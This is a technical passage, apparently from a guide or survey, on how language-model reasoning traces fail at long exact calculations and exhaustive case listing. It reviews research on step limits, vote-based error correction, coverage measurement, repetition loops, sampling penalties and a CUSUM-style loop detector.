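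The same researchers reduced multiplication errors by changing the prompt. They told Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn each number into a polynomial, so that 7,869 becomes 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9, and to multiply the polynomials. The power of x then marks each digit's place. With this prompt, Flash was more accurate than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt. Many of the original errors were therefore probably in bookkeeping, where the model got the digit products right but put them in the wrong places.

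Tests from 2026 show the same pattern with somewhat different thresholds. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), frontier models stayed above 50% accuracy up to eight-digit multiplication, smaller models collapsed at four digits, and all of them failed at 15. They could still add numbers of that size, which takes far fewer operations. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models get over 90% of three-digit multiplications right with no written reasoning, but even frontier models can't handle five-digit ones without writing out their working.

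The number of digits is only a rough guide to difficulty, so two tests of four-digit multiplication can differ greatly if one contains many round numbers. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) finds that accuracy depends strongly on the total number of digits multiplied by the number of non-zero digits. By this measure, 4,000 × 3,000 has a load of 8 × 2 = 16, and 4,173 × 3,268 has 8 × 8 = 64.

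References to earlier results add to the difficulty. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) tested models on arithmetic procedures of different lengths, some of which referred back to earlier steps. Accuracy fell as the procedures became longer and more complex. The test included no commercial frontier models.

### Is there a fixed limit at 19 to 31 steps?

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) make the stronger claim in *The Deterministic Horizon* that the Transformer architecture itself limits how many exact steps a model can follow. In their main task, the model has to rearrange a list of 8, 12 or 16 items into a given order by swapping neighbours, writing out the list after every swap. A problem's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. Four other artificial tasks involve modular arithmetic, logic circuits, short Python programs and simple machines that change state. Three more tasks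 come from existing benchmarks on software bugs, web navigation and database queries.

The researchers tested twelve models, from Llama-3.1-8B to o3 and Claude Opus 4.5. On the swapping task, accuracy fell below 50% at a depth between 19 and 31, depending on the model. On problems deeper than 20, the models solved 17% to 42% by text alone and 76% to 94% with a tool. GPT-4o's text-only accuracy fell from 87.5% at depths up to 10 to 6.6% at depths beyond 50, while its accuracy with the tool fell only from 94% to 82%.

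The tool takes the starting order and the target and returns the complete list of swaps, so the model only has to call it and report the result. The comparison therefore shows how much a model gains by handing over the whole problem, but not how much of the gap comes from errors in individual steps. Guo and colleagues call it an upper bound on the benefit of tools.

They also find that the error rate rises during a run. In their fitted model for GPT-4o, the error rate starts at 2% per step and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each further step. The fitted model predicts 35% accuracy at depth 30, close to the 34% they observed, while a constant 2% error rate would give 55%. However, the deeper problems also used longer lists, which may explain some of the rise.

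The error rate was also higher after a wrong step (8.9%) than after a correct one (3.1%), a ratio of 2.87. This fits self-conditioning, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment with inserted errors, because some problems and models produce more errors throughout, which alone would make errors cluster.

The main evidence for an architectural limit is that attempts to raise it failed. Encouraging the models to reason for longer added at most 1.2 points. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 correct solutions added 0.9 points on problems deeper than 20, but this training was tried on only one small model with a modest training set. The theory doesn't establish a limit either. The researchers calculate that a model's total attention capacity is far larger than the task needs, and say nobody has yet proved that their capacity bound is linked to the rising error rate. They also ran the reasoning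 models o3 and o3-mini only at medium effort.

Some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy reportedly falls below 50% at depth 28 and GPT-4o's at depth 22, yet GPT-4o scored higher on problems deeper than 20 (28.3% versus 24.6%). For both results to be true, Llama's accuracy would have to average about 6% beyond depth 30, a far steeper drop than GPT-4o's.

Results on other tasks are also evidence against a universal limit of about 30 steps. GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers in one turn, although it had to keep track of only one total. For a closer comparison, Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, which turns a text into a 32-character code. In each of the 64 rounds, the model has to pass four large numbers to the right tools and then shift their places. The whole procedure takes 196 tool calls.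 The four numbers contain 128 bits, compared with 44 for the order of a 16-item list.

With one provider, the model got the right code in 21 of the 34 runs that produced one. Another 71 runs, including some the researchers aborted during development, produced no code, so the true success rate is between 20% and 62%. The tools did the arithmetic in these runs and wrote each new value into the text, so the test provides little evidence about calculation by text alone. But it shows that a model can carry exact values through twice as many rounds as the supposed limit.

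The polynomial prompt reduced errors without changing the architecture, which also suggests that the range of 19 to 31 steps is specific to the models, tasks and prompts tested. A tester can treat the range as a warning that exact work of this length is unreliable, but should measure the limit again for each new model.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Reasoning models had failed at about eight disks in the tests by Shojaee and colleagues. The new system, MAKER, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, and relied on three measures:

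- **One move per request.** Each request contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the new position, which the software passes to the next request.
- **A vote on every move.** The software collects answers until one is ahead of every other by three votes.
- **Discarding suspicious answers.** The software throws out any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks again.

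Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer. If an answer needs a lead of k votes to win, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

If a model errs on 1 in 1,000 moves and there is no voting, a run of a million moves without a mistake is practically impossible. Requiring a move to lead by three votes before it is accepted cuts the chance of accepting a wrong move to about one in a billion, and the whole run then succeeds 99.9% of the time. If the model erred on 1% of moves, the same rule would give a success rate of only about 34%, and the system would need a larger lead.

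Voting works only if the errors are mostly random. If the model misreads a position in the same way every time, the wrong answer wins the vote. To check for this, the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 random moves and found none that it got wrong both times. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. In the longer answers, the model was often stuck in a confused loop over a single simple move.

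Voting on complete answers is much less effective because once nearly every full run contains an error, there may be no correct answer to vote for. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting only slightly increased how many numbers a model could add.

Software stores the position between requests and counts the votes in MAKER, so MAKER is not a run without tools in the sense used here. The prompt also supplies the strategy, so the model doesn't have to find one. The result shows that individual moves are easy for the model and that the hard part is making a very large number of them without an error. *LEAD* adds that isolating each step matters more than keeping the text short.

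### Finding the first wrong line

A tester can locate an error of this kind in five steps:

1. Recompute every line from the numbers that appear on it. A script can do this for plain arithmetic.
2. Trace each of those numbers back to the line it came from, to catch values that the model miscopied, took from the wrong place or failed to update.
3. Mark the first line that fails either check.
4. Follow the wrong value forward to see which later lines use it.
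5. Replace it with the correct value and let the model continue from there.

Here is an invented trace for 4,173 × 268. The correct product is 1,118,364.

| Line | What the trace says | Recomputed from the numbers on the line | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,173 × 8 = 33,384 | 33,384 | correct |
| 2 | 4,173 × 60 = 250,280 | 250,380 | new error |
| 3 | 33,384 + 250,280 = 283,664 | 283,664 | inherited error |
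| 4 | 4,173 × 200 = 834,600 | 834,600 | correct |
| 5 | 283,664 + 834,600 = 1,118,164 | 1,118,264 | new error |

Line 3 correctly adds a wrong number, so counting it as another mistake would exaggerate the model's error rate. Pai and Xian separate new errors from inherited ones by putting the first wrong value into an otherwise correct calculation and checking the result. In the table, the error in line 2 alone would give 1,118,264. The trace ends with 1,118,164, so it must contain a second error.

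The fourth step matters because most wrong steps have no connection to the final answer, as the *ReasoningFlow* graphs showed. If no later step uses the wrong value, something else caused the failure.

Recomputing the lines in a trace doesn't reveal missing lines. In at least seven of the long MD5 runs, the model skipped from round 39 to round 48, yet every call it made could still look valid. None of the successful runs had this gap. A written counter makes such gaps easy to see and may also prevent them. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that its models, which wrote down a counter, did not lose track of their position as the model in the MD5 runs did.

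Guo and colleagues sorted 2,847 failed traces by type of error. In 35% the model put an item in the wrong position, and in 27% it chose a suitable operation but carried it out incorrectly. In 21% it declared success too early, in 11% it returned to earlier states, and in 6% it wrote down states that can't exist. The share that returned to earlier states rose from 5% on the shallowest problems to 14% on the deepest. One model alternated between the same two lists from step 15 onwards. A repetition detector would flag that trace, but the tester should still check the lines before the loop for a mistake that may have led to it.

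One corrected run proves little, so the tester can adapt the midpoint test described earlier. The tester cuts the trace after the first wrong line, then compares 16 continuations that keep the wrong value with 16 that have the correct one. If only the corrected continuations succeed, that error caused the failure. If both groups succeed about equally often, the model can usually recover from the error, and the original run was unlucky. If the corrected continuations fail because of new errors later, the model's error rate is too high for a calculation of this length.

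In that last case, the next test is to repeat the problem with a calculator. The tool should do only arithmetic, because a code interpreter could solve the whole problem, as the solver did in the swapping task. If the model now succeeds, arithmetic was the obstacle. If it still fails, software can record the intermediate values as well and show the model the current ones at each step. If the model succeeds only with this record, that suggests that bookkeeping was the obstacle. Pai and Xian found that the two kinds of error are independent. In one version of their test, a second copy of the model did the arithmetic, and correcting all of its results didn't fix runs in which the first copy had passed on a wrong number.

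Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a way to test whether length itself makes a model less reliable. The tester measures success on short stages separately and uses those results to predict the success rate for the full task. The residual is the logarithm of the predicted rate divided by the actual one. Suppose a model completes 95% of ten-step stages when each starts from a correct intermediate result. For 100 steps this predicts 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If only 35% of the full runs succeed, the residual is ln(0.60 / 0.35) ≈ 0.54. A clearly positive residual means that something about the long run makes the later steps harder, whereas one near zero would mean that the accumulation of ordinary errors explains the failures. The tester can then replace the model's earlier mistakes with correct values, as Sinha and colleagues did, to see whether the mistakes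 or the length of the text is responsible.

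## Judging case-by-case enumeration and search

A trace can also fail even when every calculation is correct, as happened with the list of digit arrangements that was too long to finish. To judge such a trace, the tester needs to know how many cases there are, how many the model has covered, and whether a different approach would leave fewer cases to check.

### Why models list cases and what it costs

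Listing cases requires no insight, because the model only has to write down each candidate and run an easy test. With only a few dozen cases, this is often the quickest way to a reliable answer. It is also a fallback for a model that can't find the key idea. In *Learning to Reason with Insight for Informal Theorem Proving* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 had to name the main ideas behind competition problems without extended reasoning. They mostly gave vague directions and missed the central techniques.

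The cost depends on what the model lists. Here are four options for the problem on divisibility by 22, assuming 20 tokens per case:

| What the model lists | Cases | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All arrangements of the eight digits | 40,320 | 806,400 |
| Arrangements with an even last digit | 20,160 | 403,200 |
| Sets of four digits for the even positions | 70 | 1,400 |
| Sets of four digits that include the 8 | 35 | 700 |

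The last two lists are useful only after the model has worked out that each half must sum to 18. Four of the 35 sets have that sum, and their partners bring the total to eight. The remaining steps are multiplication. The short solution also lists cases, but knowing the required sum cuts the list from 806,400 tokens to 700.

### How a list goes wrong

The same problem shows what each kind of failure looks like in the text:

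| Failure | What appears in the trace |
|---|---|
| Omitted cases | The list skips 1, 4, 5, 8 and its partner, so the model counts six sets and gets 1,728 |
| Duplicate | 8, 1, 7, 2 appears as a new set after 1, 2, 7, 8, so the model counts nine sets and gets 2,592 |
| Lost place | The list restarts from an earlier entry or continues past the end |
| Wrong pruning rule | "The number is even, so the 8 must be in an even position" removes half the cases at once and gives 1,152 |
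| Budget ends midway | A correct, orderly list breaks off without a total |

A correct total doesn't prove that the list is correct. A model that misses one set and counts another twice still gets the correct total of eight.

*Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) includes real examples. One small model had to count the letter h in a string of 80 characters. It skipped a stretch that contained an h, then continued through 15 characters that weren't in the string, and counted five instead of four. Another had to find the largest number in every window of five along a list of 30 numbers. It treated the list as having 29 numbers, so it expected 25 windows instead of 26. It then counted its 25 results and took the match as confirmation.

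An ordered list is easier to keep track of because the last entry determines the next. In an unordered list, the model has to compare each new candidate with everything it has already written. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) let two Qwen3 models read only the question and the most recent part of the trace, about a tenth of the average trace length. The models kept roughly 90% of their accuracy on GSM8K and 80% on MATH-500. Under that restriction, a model could still continue an ordered list, but it could not check a new candidate against entries it could no longer read.

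If a model picked from the 35 sets at random, its first 35 picks would include only about 22 different sets. It would need about 145 picks on average to pick every set at least once. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) similarly argues that a model without a fixed order can't determine whether its list is complete, even with unlimited length.

### Measuring coverage

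A tester can measure coverage in four steps:

1. Calculate the number of cases, N, without relying on the trace.
2. Write each case in a standard form, such as digits in increasing order, and count the distinct valid ones, D.
3. Divide D by N to get the coverage.
4. Multiply the remaining cases, N − D, by the number of tokens the model has recently used per new case.

Suppose a trace has used 8,000 tokens to list 400 arrangements with an even last digit, 20 of which are duplicates. It has covered 380 of 20,160 cases, or 1.9%. At about 21 tokens per new case, the rest would take another 416,000 tokens, or more if duplicates become more common as the list grows.

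The first step is easy to get wrong. In a note on one trace, Lu and colleagues say that eight 1s and one 2 have eight different arrangements. There are nine, as the model had correctly worked out, because the 2 can go in any of nine positions.

When the tester can't calculate N, they can estimate it roughly from two separate runs. If one run finds 30 cases, the other finds 28, and 24 appear in both, N is about 30 × 28 / 24 = 35. This estimate is too low if both runs tend to miss the same cases.

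A trace that ends with "no other cases work" needs the same check. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) found that models often conclude that something doesn't exist after seeing only part of the relevant evidence. The model's own summary is also an unreliable record of what it tried. When Lu and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet list its attempts at a number puzzle, it recalled only a small share of them.

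### How often models miss cases

Lu and colleagues use a simple formula to show how skipped branches affect a search. A search tree has d levels with two branches at each decision point, and m of its endpoints are solutions. If q is the chance that the model doesn't skip a branch at a decision point, it finds at least one solution with probability

1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

Here q^(d−1) is the chance of keeping every branch on the way to one particular solution. With q = 0.95, the formula gives:

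| Depth | One solution | Ten solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 25 | 29% | 97% |
| 50 | 8% | 57% |

A search can therefore skip many branches and still succeed when a problem has many acceptable solutions. But the formula assumes a budget large enough to explore the whole tree, which at depth 25 means more than 800 million steps. A written trace would run out of tokens long before the skipped branches mattered. The formula also assumes that the solutions are independent, although skipping one branch near the root can remove several of them.

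Skipping cases does more harm when the model needs every case, because small chances of missing one add up, just as calculation errors do. With a 1% chance of missing each case, only 3% of 350-case lists would be complete.

Lu and colleagues measured coverage directly by asking six models, from an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to OpenAI's o3, to list every distinct arrangement of a set of numbers. Coverage fell for every model as the number of arrangements grew, and fell faster for the smaller ones. Part of the decline may come from the required format, which has a line for every partial arrangement and every step back. The example in the prompt takes 18 lines to list three arrangements. At that rate, with 10 tokens per line, the open models' limit of 32,768 tokens would hold only about 550 arrangements, even with no reasoning beforehand.

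The best evidence on current models comes from *HyperLogic* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven frontier models on 195 long logic problems in Chinese, without tools and at the highest reasoning settings. The models got every part right on 44.6% to 77.6% of the problems. Another model then sorted the wrong answers by type. For every model, missing or extra cases accounted for 50% to 64% of the errors, and misread rules for only 12% to 26%. All the models except GPT-5.6 Sol left out valid cases 2.4 to 3.6 times as often as they added invalid ones. The researchers suggest that models rule out possibilities too early.

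Most of the models made errors more often when the correct answer contained more cases. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two most accurate, made fewer errors on these questions. But the researchers classed an answer as large if it listed more than six cases or gave a count above 12, so this result is weak evidence about lists of hundreds.

The relationship between trace length and correctness also differed between models. On the hardest third of the problems, Claude Opus 5's correct answers had a median of 73,400 reasoning tokens and its wrong answers 9,500, so it typically failed by stopping early. GLM-5.3's wrong answers were slightly longer than its correct ones, and in 99 of its 585 runs it reached its 131,000-token limit without a usable answer. Checking only the runs that hit the limit would miss most of Claude's failures.

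A harder set of 100 problems has too many possibilities to list in text. No model scored above 16% on it without tools. Letting the models write and run code added 17 to 40 percentage points, but the best score was only 55.7%, because a program gives a wrong answer if the model mistranslates the rules.

### Brute force or insight

Han, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Creativity or Brute Force?*, studied when models search exhaustively even though a shorter solution exists. They collected 242 mathematical and 236 logical puzzles from a puzzle website and gave them to seven models. OpenAI's o3 judged whether each solution used brute force, which the paper defines as a simple, exhaustive search through the possibilities.

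Every model sometimes used brute force on puzzles whose human solution didn't use it. Stronger models generally did so less often. Brute force was also more common on puzzles where a model couldn't accurately summarise the human solution, which supports the idea that models list cases when they can't find the insight.

One puzzle asks for an arrangement of the digits 11337799 that is prime when read in either direction, as is every pair of neighbouring digits. There are 2,520 different arrangements, but a 9 can only stand next to a 7, because 91, 93 and 99 aren't prime. o3 used this to reduce the list to nine candidates.

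In another puzzle, the task is to find a number that isn't a palindrome but whose cube is. A DeepSeek model tested small numbers, tried some negative ones, and then returned to numbers it had already rejected. It answered 26, although it had calculated that 26³ is 17,576, which isn't a palindrome. The only known solution is 2,201. An orderly search would have found it in about 88,000 tokens if each cube took 40.

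Telling models not to use brute force reduced how often they used it but hardly changed their accuracy. On the mathematical puzzles, o3 scored 79.6% with or without this instruction. A hint specific to the puzzle raised its score to 82.8%.

### Leaving a good approach too early

A model can also fail by abandoning an approach too early, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call underthinking in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. They studied early reasoning models, including QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, and used another model to split each trace wherever the approach changed. On AIME 2024, wrong answers contained 225% more tokens than correct ones and 418% more changes of approach. Harder problems also lead to more switching, so these figures alone don't show that switching caused the errors.

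The researchers showed two judge models each abandoned approach along with the correct answer, and asked whether the approach could lead to that answer. More than 70% of the wrong responses contained at least one approach that a judge confidently approved. The researchers measure underthinking as the share of a wrong response that comes after the first such approach. In their main example, a promising approach ended after 411 tokens and the model wrote 7,270 more, which gives a score of 94.6%.

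Judging errors alone could produce the 70% figure. In a validation test, the judges wrongly approved 18.2% of incorrect approaches. If those errors are independent, a response with six incorrect approaches would have a 70% chance of getting at least one approved. The judges also approved early approaches more often than later ones, which is more convincing evidence. When the researchers made words such as "alternatively" less likely near the start of each approach, QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 38.3% to 44.1%, so some of its switches between approaches probably did harm. DeepSeek-R1 gained only one percentage point.

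In *TsuGO*, Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how models divide their effort between options, using 600 problems from the board game Go in which the player must find the move that saves or captures a group of stones. They turned each trace into a tree with a branch for every first move the model considered. When the models had to propose moves themselves, they often left the right one out of the tree or wrote little about it.

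Accuracy was higher when the prompt listed four possible moves. On the hard problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 33% with the list and 19% without it. But guessing from four moves would score 25%, so the higher score doesn't show that the model could recognise the right move. KataGo, a Go program that uses a neural network to guide its search, scored 43% on the hard problems without the list, and an unguided search scored 1%.

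### Repetitive checking in logic problems

In *The Tell-Tale Trace*, Sourav and Balwani (2026) looked for signs of failure in the order of a model's steps. Each problem they gave the model was a set of clauses such as "A or B" and "not A or B". The model had to decide whether the variables could be set to true or false so that every clause held, and a separate program determined the right answer. They used simple text rules to label each sentence the model wrote by its function, such as planning, trying values, checking or going back.

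The researchers then took problems that one model got wrong and another got right, and compared the two traces. The cycle rate measures how often a trace returns to a recent pattern of steps. Transition entropy measures how much the order of sentence types varies, and is zero if each type is always followed by one particular type.

| | Llama3-8B, wrong | Qwen3-14B, right | Llama3-8B, wrong | Llama3-70B, right |
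|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 3,294 | 7,936 | 3,555 | 2,284 |
| Sentences that check | 61% | 49% | 61% | 64% |
| Cycle rate | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Transition entropy | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

In the 105 comparisons with Qwen3-14B, the failing traces cycled more and varied less, but did not clearly differ in how many of the clauses they mentioned (p = 0.206). A model can therefore mention every relevant condition and still fail because it keeps making the same kind of check.

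Sourav and Balwani call the repetition and reduced variety "the robust signature" of failure. But within the Llama family, the differences almost disappear, and the wrong traces are longer instead of shorter. Much of the gap in the first comparison probably comes from differences in how Qwen and Llama models write. The failing traces also average only about 40 sentences, and the researchers kept looping and cut-off runs in a separate category, so the measures would need testing on long runs before anyone used them to detect a stall.

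### Getting stuck near an almost correct solution

Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, studied networks that reason in a hidden state, a long list of numbers, instead of in text. Such a network repeatedly applies the same layers to its state, and the researchers decoded an answer after each pass. For a given puzzle, they started the network from each point in a 200-by-200 grid of slightly different states and counted the passes until its answer stopped changing. On hard puzzles, a tiny change in the starting state could greatly increase the number of passes, and maps of these counts showed fractal patterns.

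The slow runs lingered near saddle points, states that attract the network from some directions and repel it in others. These states decoded to almost correct solutions, such as Sudoku grids with repeated digits or maze routes that led to a dead end.

These results don't carry over directly to written traces. Most of the networks are small puzzle solvers, and the one language model has 140 million parameters. Each new hidden state replaces the last, while a written trace keeps every rejected attempt. The researchers also excluded any group of starting states in which more than 1% of runs reached the limit on passes. The study therefore explains why some runs take a long time to finish but provides little evidence about runs that never finish. Its claim that slowdowns are an "inevitable consequence of problem hardness" goes well beyond this evidence.

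*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar finding for a larger, 3.5-billion-parameter model that reasons in a hidden state. The model changed its answer partway through in 32% of cases, and the answer it gave up was usually the wrong option closest in meaning to the question.

It is an open question whether near misses also trap written reasoning, but a tester can look for the pattern by counting how many of the problem's conditions each candidate meets. In the invented traces on divisibility by 22, the model keeps returning to the total of 4,608, which meets every condition except the even last digit.

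### When listing cases is the right method

Checking every case is a valid proof if the list is complete and each check is correct. It can also be short when one step rules out many cases. For example, the clauses "A or B", "not A or B", "A or not B" and "not A or not B" cannot all be true. If A is true, the second clause requires B to be true and the fourth requires it to be false. If A is false, the first and third clauses conflict in the same way. This proof checks two cases instead of all four combinations of values for A and B.

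Sourav and Balwani found that Llama3-70B rarely reasoned like this on problems with no solution. Instead, it tried individual assignments and wrongly reported that one worked. They reran 60 of these problems with a prompt that told the model to split into cases, follow the consequences and look for contradictions. Accuracy rose from 13.3% to 85%, compared with 10% when the prompt only asked the model to try again.

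All 60 problems were unsatisfiable, though, and the researchers didn't require a valid proof, so a prompt that merely made the model more willing to answer "unsatisfiable" would also have raised the score. The weakness may be specific to older models, since Zhang and colleagues report that three frontier models now score 97% to 98% on SATBench, which turns such formulas into word puzzles.

Listing small cases can also lead to the insight that makes a long list unnecessary. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) gives models general hints, including "Consider small or special cases first to build intuition". One puzzle in Han and colleagues' collection is to find the largest number of pieces that n straight cuts can make from a pizza. One to four cuts give 2, 4, 7 and 11 pieces. The increases are 2, 3 and 4 because a new cut can cross every earlier one, and crossing k cuts adds k + 1 pieces. This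 gives n(n + 1)/2 + 1 pieces for any n.

A pattern that holds in small cases can fail in larger ones. Joining every pair of points on a circle with straight lines divides the circle into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points, but at most 31, not 32, for six. So when a trace moves from small cases to a general rule, the tester should check whether the model explains why the rule holds or at least tests it on a larger case.

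## Stopping, redirecting and retraining models that stall

Which remedies a tester can use on a stalled run depends on how much of the system they control. Changing the sampling settings requires only setting an option in the software. Stopping a run partway requires a program that monitors the trace, or the network's internal activity, as the model writes. Retraining requires access to the model's weights. It makes sense to start with the sampling settings, because more elaborate remedies sometimes help less than setting a sensible temperature.

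Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Word Salad Chopper*, built a program that cuts loops short. They tested it on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B at temperature 0, and also ran the model without it at 0.6:

| Setting | MATH-500 | Tokens | GPQA Diamond | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 72.2% | 8,126 | 32.8% | 23,449 |
| Temperature 0, loops cut | 72.6% | 4,253 | 31.8% | 10,004 |
| Temperature 0.6 | 81.6% | 4,485 | 35.9% | 7,790 |

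Cutting the loops halved the length and left accuracy almost unchanged. Raising the temperature saved about as many tokens and improved accuracy on MATH-500 by nine points. Any other remedy should therefore have to beat runs at the recommended temperature, because almost any remedy looks good compared with greedy decoding.

### Repetition penalties

Repetition penalties, which lower the scores of tokens already in the text, come in three common kinds:

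- A **presence penalty** subtracts a fixed amount from every token that has already appeared.
- A **frequency penalty** subtracts an amount for each time the token has appeared.
- **DRY**, short for "don't repeat yourself", penalises a token only if it would continue a sequence that the text already contains. The penalty grows with the length of that sequence.

Subtracting d from a token's score divides its odds by e^d if the other tokens have no penalty. Suppose a loop's next token has a probability of 0.9999, or odds of 9,999 to 1. A presence penalty of 1 lowers the probability only to 0.9997, so the loop continues. A frequency penalty of 0.5 accumulates with each appearance, so after 20 appearances it totals 10 and lowers the probability to 31%.

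But some programs count only recent tokens. llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models, counts the last 64 by default. If the loop repeats a 20-token line, a token that occurs once per line appears at most four times in that window, so the penalty never exceeds 2 and the probability stays above 0.999.

Counting tokens over the whole trace also penalizes necessary repetition, such as the digits and equals signs in a calculation. When Xie and colleagues tested the penalties at temperature 0.6, the frequency penalty lowered accuracy from 90.8% to 43.8% on MATH-500 and from 37.9% to 13.3% on AIME 2025. They conclude that penalties are too volatile to use. The presence penalty did better in their tests, lowering accuracy by one point on MATH-500 but raising it by about four points on AIME 2025 and five on GPQA Diamond. Those gains could easily be chance, since the two sets have only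 30 and 198 questions.

DRY avoids penalising single tokens. Its formula is

penalty = λ · b^(M − a)

where M is the length of the earlier match that the token would extend. The defaults are λ = 0.8, b = 1.75 and a = 2, and matches shorter than a carry no penalty. Take the trace "So the sum is 18. So the sum is 18. So the sum is 18", with each word or number as one token. When the model is about to write the second "is", the match is "So the sum", so M is 3 and the penalty is 1.4. At the third "is" the match is eight tokens long and the penalty is 23, which would break almost any loop.

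### When a loop locks

How strong a penalty has to be depends on how firmly the loop holds. Chen and Wang measure this one copy at a time. If the repeated unit has L tokens, and q₁ to q_L are the probabilities that the model writes each one as expected, then

escape probability per repetition = 1 − q₁ · q₂ · … · q_L

If a loop repeats a 20-token passage and each token has a probability of 0.9999, the chance of escaping is 0.2% per copy, so the loop would last another 500 copies on average, or 10,000 tokens. After 200 copies, the median escape probability without truncation ranged from 10% for Llama-3.2-3B to about 0.016% for Qwen3-8B. At 0.016%, a loop would last about 6,300 more copies on average.

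A loop is locked when its escape probability is zero. Top-p sampling can cause this by discarding every token except the loop's next one. A repetition penalty with a fixed maximum can't rule out a lock, because the loop's next token may outscore the alternatives by more than that maximum. A penalty that keeps growing eventually overcomes any such lead, as long as some plausible tokens haven't yet appeared in the text.

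In some loops, DRY's penalty stops growing because a match can't extend across a newline, colon, quotation mark or asterisk, a rule meant to protect formatting. If the model writes each "So the sum is 18" on its own line, the match is at most four tokens long and the penalty is at most 2.45. That lowers a token's probability from 0.9999 only to 0.9988, so top-p sampling at 0.9 still discards every other token. Chen and Wang tested this by inserting colons into repeated sentences at different intervals. Of the loops that top-p had locked, DRY left 61% locked when the longest stretch without a colon was six tokens and 0.2% when it was eight.

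A second proposed penalty depends on c, the number of earlier places where the same 24 tokens came just before the same next token, ignoring line breaks and punctuation. Once c reaches 2, the penalty is 0.8 · 3^(c − 2), so it grows from 0.8 to 2.4, 7.2 and 21.6 as c rises from 2 to 5. Adding this penalty to DRY gives DRY-C.

To test it, they had five models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters write tables, lists, JSON and similar formats, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. They measured the effect on reasoning separately. The last four columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the default sampler:

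| Sampler | Loops at the limit, of 1,800 runs | Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 319 | – | – | – | – |
| DRY | 150 | −2.5 | −14.2 | −5.1 | −11.4 |
| DRY-C | 0 | −2.1 | −13.6 | −5.1 | −10.8 |
| Count term only | 1 | −0.6 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −1.0 |

DRY-C removed every loop that ran to the token limit but lost nearly as much accuracy as DRY. The loss comes from penalizing repeated sequences as short as three tokens, because derivations constantly repeat short expressions. On one problem, Qwen3-4B correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2) and then boxed (a + 5)(a + 2). DRY is meant to prevent endless runs, but on MATH-500 it produced more of them. Qwen3-4B failed 85 problems under DRY that it had solved without it, and it ran out of tokens on 58 of those.

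The count term alone is therefore the better choice for reasoning. Chen and Wang supply it as a patch to llama.cpp, so users of hosted models will rarely have it. Their evidence on loops comes from formatted output, not long mathematics. The term also responds only to verbatim repetition, so it would miss a model that rewords its doubts or tests case 41, then case 42, with the same result each time.

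Some loops barely respond to sampling settings. *Can Editing 1 Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the paper on Gemma 4's factual lists, reports loops in up to 95% of runs. They persisted through most sampling adjustments, reworded prompts and a change of software. Editing one neuron fixed this kind of repetition, but the researchers think the same edit probably can't cure "doom loops".

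### A detector that accumulates warning signs

Software can also watch for a stall and step in. The detector in *Circular Reasoning* aims to raise an alarm before a statement loop becomes verbatim. It leaves out numerical loops, because repeated digits are often part of a correct calculation. It works sentence by sentence:

1. Average the activity in the network's last layer over all the tokens of sentence i. This gives a list of numbers, vᵢ.
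2. Turn the list into one score, xᵢ = w · vᵢ + b. Training on looping and normal text sets w and b, and a positive score means that the sentence resembles a loop.
3. Update a running total: Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r). Here r is the average score in runs that don't loop.
4. Raise an alarm if the total stays above a threshold H for p sentences in a row. The researchers set H as a multiple of the highest total they saw in a separate set of normal runs.

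This method, called a cumulative sum or CUSUM, reacts to many slightly suspicious sentences but ignores a single odd one. Here is an invented example with r = −1, H = 5 and p = 3:

| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Running total | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 10.5 |

Sentence 3 has a positive score, but sentence 4 brings the total back down. The total climbs steadily from sentence 5, and the alarm comes at sentence 8.

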